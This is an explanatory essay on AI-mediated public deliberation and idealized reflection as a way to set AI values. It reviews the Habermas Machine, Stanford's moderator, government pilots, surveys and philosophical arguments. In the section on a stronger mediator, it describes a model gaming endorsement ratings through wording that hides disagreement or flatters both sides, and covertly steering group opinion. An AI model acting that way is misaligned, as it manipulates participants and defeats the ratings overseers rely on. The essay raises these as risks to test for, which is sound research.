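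Stanford's online platform moderated the groups without a human. It kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had been quiet and intervened when someone was uncivil. It also led each group through an agenda of proposals, with arguments for and against each one, and asked the members to vote on whether they had discussed a proposal enough.

Between August and late September, participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Of the 27 questions that divided people most, 22 showed significant changes compared with the control group. Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more open to new nuclear plants.

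The parties ended up closer together, mainly because Republicans moved towards Democrats. Good evidence may have caused this, since people who began as skeptics also became more likely to accept factual statements about climate change. A slant in the briefing or the expert panels may also have contributed, although the organizers had tried to balance both. All 104 groups shared these materials, so agreement between them can't rule out a slant.

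The deliberation still seemed to affect participants' political preferences a year later. Just before the 2022 midterm elections, participants who considered climate important to their vote were more likely than similar controls to want a Democratic Congress, while those who considered it unimportant were less likely to. Fishkin and colleagues interpret this as people connecting their votes more closely to the issue they had discussed. They found no such pattern for crime or democracy, which were not on the agenda.

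This is much stronger evidence about real forums than an hour with five strangers provides, and it shows that organizers can run many groups at once without human moderators. But the control group only answered surveys, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole event. To isolate the automated moderator's effect, the researchers would have had to assign some groups to a human moderator. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators, but those projects involved different people.

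The trial also covers one topic and one set of materials, so for a decision about AI it counts as a single run. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), the platform was used for dozens of deliberations between 2018 and 2025. Comparing how much opinions moved in each would help show how much results vary from one event to the next.

### What governments have tried

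Most public uses of AI in deliberation have no control group. In July 2025, Washington, D.C., began testing Deliberation.io, a website where people answer a policy question, read other responses, vote on them and answer follow-up questions. The city's technology office, OCTO, built it with researchers from MIT and Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that one of them, Jiaxin Pei, said the team's main question was whether AI can help moderate conversations among 100, 200, 300 or more people, so the researchers still considered the problem of scale unsolved when the pilot began.

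More than 100 residents took part in or around a listening session that month, which combined the website with ordinary breakout groups. OCTO's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025) reports that residents wanted "no wrong front door", meaning a single place to find any city service. Renters asked for one contact point for their rights and benefits, and homeowners asked for a property profile covering taxes and permits. Residents also wanted plain language and protection for their data.

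OCTO says the feedback validated a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals. That may be true, but it's hard to judge how much influence residents had without knowing what feedback would have changed the plan. The breakout groups and the website also operated together, so we can't tell from the summary what the AI contributed.

Four months after the launch, the city was still collecting answers on how much its government should support AI innovation. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reports that the site did not verify where participants lived. The city's chief technology officer was content with this because he also wanted to hear from commuters. The lack of verification probably does little harm in a local consultation, but a procedure for guiding powerful AI would need stricter checks on who was answering.

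The broadest survey of such projects is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which the OECD produced with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries, most of them pilots or one-off efforts. The OECD found the cases through desk research and warns that the findings don't generalize to other uses of AI in citizen participation.

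Sorting text was among the most common uses, along with translation and chatbots that answer questions. Officials in Cambridge, UK, estimated that an AI tool had halved the time they needed to analyze residents' comments on neighborhood design. In France, software helped group contributions to a national consultation that received 1.9 million online submissions. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) adds a Finnish consultation on Polis with more than 18,000 participants. These cases are evidence that software can handle a great many opinions, but not that participants reconsidered theirs.

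Live deliberation has so far been much smaller. In Chile, 514 people discussed pensions and health care over three days on Stanford's platform. The virtual assembly in the Habermas Machine study had 200 people. The OECD describes the study as a virtual assembly of 5,734 people, but that is the total for all its experiments, nearly 30 times the size of the assembly itself.

Observation without a control group can still show whether people turn up, whether the software works, who gets left out and what officials do with the result. It can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. It can't show what people would have concluded without the procedure, because the news and conversations with friends could also have changed their views.

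### Parties, media and lobbying

People would start arguing about a procedure with real power before it began, whereas nobody campaigned to influence the five strangers in a Habermas Machine session. Gastil describes a Connecticut experiment in which opinions on sharing tax revenue between towns began to shift before the event, as people prepared for it. Deliberation had less effect on opinions about expanding a nearby airport, which people already cared about. An experiment on unfamiliar questions could therefore overstate how much people would change their minds about a question that had been in the news for months.

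Political parties can also limit a deliberation's influence on other voters. Statements from a citizens' panel can inform those voters and change how they vote, but according to Gastil, the effects can disappear when party leaders tell their supporters something different. A reflection procedure might persuade everyone who took part but not people whose party rejected its conclusions.

Officials may ignore the result as well. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, argues that well-designed processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that don't change policy. Recommendations tend to have more effect when officials have promised in advance to vote on them or respond to them, and when enough of the wider public is paying attention. Larger and more contested questions usually take longer and meet more resistance, and the question of what powerful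 AI should do would be among the largest and most contested.

Once a procedure has influence, people have a reason to lobby it. If a company could shape the briefing, the wording of the question or the choice of AI mediator, it could get the answer it wanted without persuading a million participants. Short experiments don't test for this because the researchers control all three and have no commercial reason to favor one answer about the voting age.

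### A different mediator

The Habermas Machine's 2023 sessions used versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model that the team had trained further for the task. Far more capable models now exist, and a future procedure would presumably use one of them as its mediator. Participants would then be receiving a different treatment, even if the instructions and the number of people stayed the same.

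A stronger model isn't automatically a better mediator. Tessler and colleagues found that their system, the Habermas Machine, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had received only instructions. The Habermas Machine had learned from thousands of participants' ratings and rankings, and the team expected a larger model with the same training to do better still. A newer model could also check facts and keep people on topic, which the Habermas Machine couldn't do.

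The training rewards statements people endorse. A weak model may have few ways to get endorsements other than describing the group's views clearly. A stronger model might also find wording that hides a disagreement, flatters both sides or makes one option sound like the natural compromise. Participants could then rate its statements higher while learning less about what the others think. The ratings would no longer measure the same thing, which is a problem of construct validity as well as external validity.

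Persuasion is a particular worry because newer models have changed people's political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. To check whether their system was steering people, Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups in the virtual assembly whose statements leaned towards agreeing with a proposal also moved towards agreeing with it. The link was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, with a standard error of about 0.07). This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. It also applies only to that model, and a more persuasive model would need its own test.

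Human facilitators can influence groups even when they aren't supposed to. Gastil describes a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, where more than 3,500 people met for a day in groups of about two dozen. The organizers randomly assigned members of the political elite to lead the groups. Across a wide range of issues, the leader's positions strongly predicted what the group said it supported.

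With roughly 150 groups and many different leaders, some of the leaders' influences would cancel out in the national average. But if one AI model mediates every group, its influence points in the same direction each time, so adding groups doesn't reduce it. Using models from different developers would help, but only if their leanings differ.

The risk that a stronger AI will sway the outcome depends on what the AI does. Stanford's AI moderator manages turns and moves the group through its agenda, while participants make the arguments. Replacing it with a stronger model might change little if its tasks stayed the same. The Habermas Machine writes the text that people are asked to endorse, which gives a persuasive model far more opportunity to affect the outcome.

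Larger groups will probably also require a different model, because Tessler and colleagues expect groups of hundreds to need newer systems that can read more text at once. If a trial with 500 people and a new model gave a different result from the original experiments, nobody could tell whether the group size or the model caused the difference unless researchers had first run the new model with groups of five.

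Researchers could test for steering at the same time. In half of the groups, they would secretly tell the mediator to favor one side while still writing statements that people would endorse. They would explain this to participants afterwards. If these groups moved towards the favored side and rated the statements as fair as the other groups did, then high ratings would not protect against a biased mediator. Repeating the test with an older and a newer model would show whether the danger grows as models improve.

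## Surveys and philosophical arguments about idealized reflection

A more persuasive mediator could raise agreement without improving anyone's thinking, so a rise in agreement doesn't show that people have reflected well. Philosophers disagree about what reflecting well involves, but a procedure for settling the values of powerful AI should probably have at least four properties:

- Stability under further reflection. If participants kept thinking and heard new arguments, they would keep their conclusion.
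- Similar results from different starting orders. Groups that took the same questions or arguments in a different order would end up in roughly the same place.
- Openness to reasons. Good arguments would move people, and bad ones mostly wouldn't.
- Acceptance by those who lose. People on the losing side would still agree that the procedure had the right to decide.

A procedure could have all four and still reach a bad answer. One that lacks any of them could still reach a good answer, since most slaveholders would have rejected a sound verdict against slavery. The list also reflects some values. For example, someone who believes that scripture has settled a question won't see openness to reasons as a virtue on that question.

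The table shows which of these properties each kind of study measured.

| Kind of study | Stability | Different orders | Openness to reasons | Acceptance by losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediation in groups of five | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Chatbot before a group chat | No | No | Partly | No |
| Interviews about values | No | No | No | Partly |
| Weekend forum with a follow-up | Partly | No | No | No |
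| AI persuasion experiments | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Order experiments with philosophers | No | Yes | No | No |

"Partly" is an overstatement in most cases. The follow-ups measured whether opinions lasted, which differs from whether they are stable under reflection, since people may forget the arguments. The people who accepted the mediator's statements, or their value's position on the moral graph, had little to lose by doing so.

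The persuasion experiments are the best evidence on whether people are open to reasons. They suggest that people can respond to evidence and argument but still be bad at telling which claims to trust.

Group agreement, the main outcome in the Habermas Machine study, isn't one of the four properties, and a group could have all four and remain divided.

### Does an AI-drafted consensus count as deliberation?

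Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, argues that the Habermas Machine leaves out most of what makes deliberation valuable. Participants only write and rate in private, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees with it. The system searches for the text that best satisfies the preferences people already have, whereas Palomo Hernández thinks deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

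He also thinks the designers misread Habermas. In Habermas's account, people who deliberate must be open to agreement, but they may never reach it. Any decision remains open to challenge, as do the topics and the procedure. The Habermas Machine always produces a group statement. If two participants discover that their positions are irreconcilable, the procedure has no step for recording that, though it would be worth knowing.

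Some of this goes too far. Participants could criticize the first draft and give the final one a low rating. In the first main experiment, more than 60 percent of groups were not unanimous at the end. Opinions also changed during the hour. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that groups could use the tool on topics they chose themselves.

His point about argument is harder to answer. Participants learn other people's reasons only if those reasons appear in a short statement that an AI wrote to win approval. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may settle on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield". If a statement doesn't make clear who loses, high ratings can't show that the losers accept it. Researchers could have the mediator add a sentence identifying who would have to give something up, then check how those people rate the statement.

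### Different idealizations, different values

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there might be no single answer to what people would value, even if they had all the relevant facts and could debate for as long as they liked.

He criticizes a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, on which something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some process that improved your thinking. This view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness.

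Other cases are less simple. Francene would rather vacation in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. Carlsmith supposes that reflection would lead her to put New York first. But she could make her preferences consistent by dropping any one of the three:

- If she drops Los Angeles over New York, her favorite is New York.
- If she drops New York over San Francisco, her favorite is San Francisco.
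- If she drops San Francisco over Los Angeles, her favorite is Los Angeles.

She may already know everything relevant about the three cities. The preference she drops could then depend on which pair she happens to think about first.

Somebody therefore has to choose how the reflection will work. Carlsmith considers three ways to make that choice, and finds problems with each.

One seemingly neutral way to idealize a person's reflection is to give them full information, but a being that knew everything might be unrecognizable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. It's unclear whether he should trust this being if the alternative is a world of happy puppies. The order in which someone learned the facts might also affect their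 conclusions, and the facts alone don't determine how to weigh one value against another. Designers could add requirements such as empathy or calm, but these would reflect the designers' own values.

Another option is to let people's present attitudes determine how they should reflect. However, people have conflicting attitudes about this too, and some would choose badly. For example, a person might prefer a process that protected a false belief from further questions.

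The remaining option is to use the procedure that people would choose after reflecting, but that test is circular, and almost any procedure could pass it. Someone able to brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. This is a problem for the stability criterion, since a conclusion might be stable only because the procedure had destroyed people's ability to doubt it.

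Carlsmith also describes a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Its readers are glad they read it. An experiment could measure how many people it converts and for how long, but the data wouldn't show whether they had gained an insight or lost something important.

The choice of procedure may matter less than these examples suggest. Many procedures might lead to similar values, or at least rule out the same things. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would want to torture cats or spend his resources on eating bricks. Experiments can help test for this kind of agreement. If private mediation, open discussion and a month of individual study all led people to the same view, the choice between them would matter less. If the results differed, though, the experiment couldn't show which to follow.

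Deferring to a reflection procedure may make sense for people who are unsure what they value. If good procedures converge, they gain by following one, and if not, no answer is better than another and they lose nothing. But if good procedures don't converge, a person with firm convictions could lose something she cares about by following a procedure that is no more correct than the others.

Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their idealized selves as advisers, but must decide for themselves how much to listen to them. If a whole society has to decide, its members would need to agree on which procedure to follow, even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

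### Would people accept a result they dislike?

Some evidence suggests that they might. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) surveyed about 1,000 US online workers. As expected, respondents disagreed sharply about specific moral questions. About 20 percent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. More than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years.

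The researchers then asked whether a good social policy is one that:

- a representative body, such as a democratic government, creates
- a team of world-class experts creates
- maximizes happiness
- most people consent to
- the respondent's friends and family agree with
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree.

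They asked about each of these seven mechanisms in four scenarios:

1. The question gave no particular setting.
2. The respondent imagined a good future society where everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, has their physical needs met and is trying to find the best solution.
3. In the same society, the mechanism reached the opposite of the respondent's own moral view.
4. In the same society, it reached the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion.

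Average approval rose from the first scenario to the second, then fell in the third and again in the fourth. Even in the fourth, respondents on balance approved of six of the seven mechanisms, all except agreement among friends and family. People who didn't expect to change their minds about abortion still seemed fairly willing to let a procedure overrule them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call this only "mild evidence" that people's support for the mechanisms is robust. Some of the approval could come from acquiescence bias, the tendency of people who take surveys to favor positive answers. The respondents were all American and not nationally representative, the questions about mechanisms didn't mention AI, and people might behave differently in real life.

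Respondents also tended to expect the mechanisms to reach conclusions that matched their own views. Those who expected this more strongly tended to approve of the mechanisms more, but every correlation was below 0.5, so expectations accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in approval (0.5² = 0.25).

Two of the seven, "maximizes happiness" and "most people consent to," describe what a good policy achieves rather than a procedure for finding one. A respondent can approve of maximizing happiness without agreeing to let anyone in particular decide which policy would do that.

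In a follow-up survey with the same title, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe (2022) tested whether the result was robust. Some respondents rated how good the outcome would be instead of how much they agreed with a statement, and this made little difference. That somewhat reduces concern about acquiescence bias, but asking some people to rate the opposite claim, such as that society should not settle policy by expert debate, would be a stronger check.

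Approval did fall when the decision-makers' moral or political views differed from the respondent's, or when the question reminded respondents that people have flaws. It was also much lower when smart, benevolent AIs rather than smart, benevolent humans made the decisions in the imagined future society. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people seem willing to hand power to a procedure as long as they think trustworthy humans control it.

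In a third survey, also called *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* (2023), the team asked 1,000 Americans how developers should instruct a very capable AI assistant, government adviser or robot worker. The least popular option was letting the company choose the instructions, and the most popular was telling the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed best for society. Another option, doing what users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it", is closer to idealized reflection. The researchers report that reflective options generally did better than the others.

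*Aligned with who*, a short commentary, notes that the most popular instruction seems to leave the most to the AI's judgment, although respondents to the follow-up survey had been reluctant to let AIs decide. It suggests that the different settings might explain this apparent conflict, or that it might be noise. The answers are compatible, though, because the third survey assumed that a powerful AI existed. Someone could want that AI to serve society rather than its maker and still prefer to have humans in charge. "Best for society" also lets each respondent imagine the outcome they would choose.

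### Agreeing in advance and living with the verdict

People who said they would accept defeat on abortion gave up nothing by saying so. The question also told them that everyone in the society was wise and well meaning. In practice nobody would have that assurance, and people who disliked the verdict would have a reason to doubt that the others were wise and well meaning.

Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a procedure is sound. She is confident in her view on abortion, so she expects a sound procedure to contradict it only 20 percent of the time, and an unsound one to do so half the time. If the verdict goes against her, the chance that the procedure is sound becomes:

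(0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 62 percent

If she is surer of her view and thinks a sound procedure would contradict it only 5 percent of the time, it becomes:

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 29 percent

A respondent might have answered the survey sincerely and still reject the verdict, for reasons other than resentment at losing. A verdict against her lowers her trust in the procedure more when her conviction is stronger, so the people most likely to fight over control of AI may also be the quickest to reject a procedure that rules against them.

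Living with a verdict also has consequences that a survey question leaves out. Someone might accept a ban on abortion in the abstract but feel differently when her daughter is pregnant. Someone else might accept legal abortion but object when a clinic opens nearby. Both would also hear from allies who wanted to reopen the question.

Researchers could measure acceptance more directly on a small scale. A group could choose a procedure, use it to set a rule for a chatbot, and use that chatbot for a month. Members who had wanted a different rule could pay a small amount from their earnings to switch to it. The share of them who paid would measure acceptance better than what they had said beforehand.

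### Testing the human parts first

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue that researchers can test parts of an alignment method before powerful AI exists. Debate, for instance, depends on whether a human judge can tell which of two AI systems is being honest. In 2019, AI systems couldn't argue well in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play both debaters, with one assigned to lie. Human stand-ins are less necessary now that AI systems can argue well, but researchers still have to test procedures meant for future systems with the people and models available today.

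The human parts of a procedure should change less than the AI. Researchers can already test whether people notice a biased mediator or reach different conclusions when the order of the questions changes. They can also train participants who do badly, because the aim is to get good judgments from people rather than to learn how they behave in everyday life.

Irving and Askell think comparisons between methods may carry over to new conditions better than absolute results do. For the Habermas Machine, the finding that critiques improve a statement might still hold even if the average gain of 8 points in group agreement does not.

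But a procedure can fail even if every part does well separately. If it needs ten parts to work, and each works 95 percent of the time independently of the rest, all ten will work only about 60 percent of the time:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The parts may also affect one another, since a judge who catches a clumsy human liar may still believe a fluent AI. Irving and Askell worry most about this kind of false success because experts who are good at honest debate may have little practice at lying.

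They also suspect that debate would correct judges' biases if the judges are above some threshold of ability, and worsen those biases if they are below it. They describe this as an intuition, but if they are right, a procedure that did well in a test could do harm on questions that were only slightly harder.

### When does a failure count?

Irving and Askell expect alignment to become harder as AI improves, so they suggest that a negative result "might be easier to believe" than a positive one. A common, stronger version of this idea is that tests under easy conditions can show that a procedure fails but never that it works. If harder conditions can only make a procedure perform worse, one that fails an easy test will also fail a hard one.

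Participants in the hour-long experiments were cooperative, and nobody lobbied them, but they had very little time and perhaps not much reason to care. A large procedure could give people months to think about something that mattered to them, so a procedure that failed in an hour might succeed under those conditions.

The low approval for AI decision-makers is informative because respondents could assume that the AIs were brilliant and benevolent, and approving had no consequences for them. In practice, they would have to judge the AIs' motives for themselves and live with the decisions. If people resist AI decision-makers even under such favorable assumptions, that is fairly strong evidence against a plan that relies on them accepting whatever benevolent AIs decide. Greater familiarity with AI might still change their minds, since Hobbhahn and Landgrebe published the result before the release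 of ChatGPT.

Irving and Askell describe an informal debate that failed in a way better conditions might have prevented. Two experts argued about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, and one of them lied. The lay judge had little interaction with them and picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert hadn't realized. In a second debate, about how quickly quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who read the transcript all identified the honest debater.

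After the first debate, someone might have concluded that laypeople can't judge arguments about theoretical computer science. The second suggests that they may only need a chance to ask what the question means. (With one debate of each kind, on different questions, it's also possible that the second was simply easier.)

How much failing a short test should count against a procedure depends on how often workable procedures fail it. Suppose half of all proposed procedures would work at full scale, and 60 percent of the rest still pass an hour-long experiment because the conditions are favorable.

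| Workable procedures that pass the short test | Chance of working at full scale after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 61% | 11% |
| 70% | 54% | 43% |

In the first row, a pass raises the chance of success from 50 to 61 percent, while a failure lowers it to 11 percent. In the second row, where many good procedures need more than an hour, neither result changes the estimate much.

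Researchers should therefore find out why a procedure failed, and repeat the test with that problem removed, before giving up on the procedure. The new test could give participants a day if they ran out of time, or let them ask about the question if they misunderstood it. But if participants still endorsed a false claim after a day, with a good reason to care and the means to check what an AI told them, another month would probably not help.
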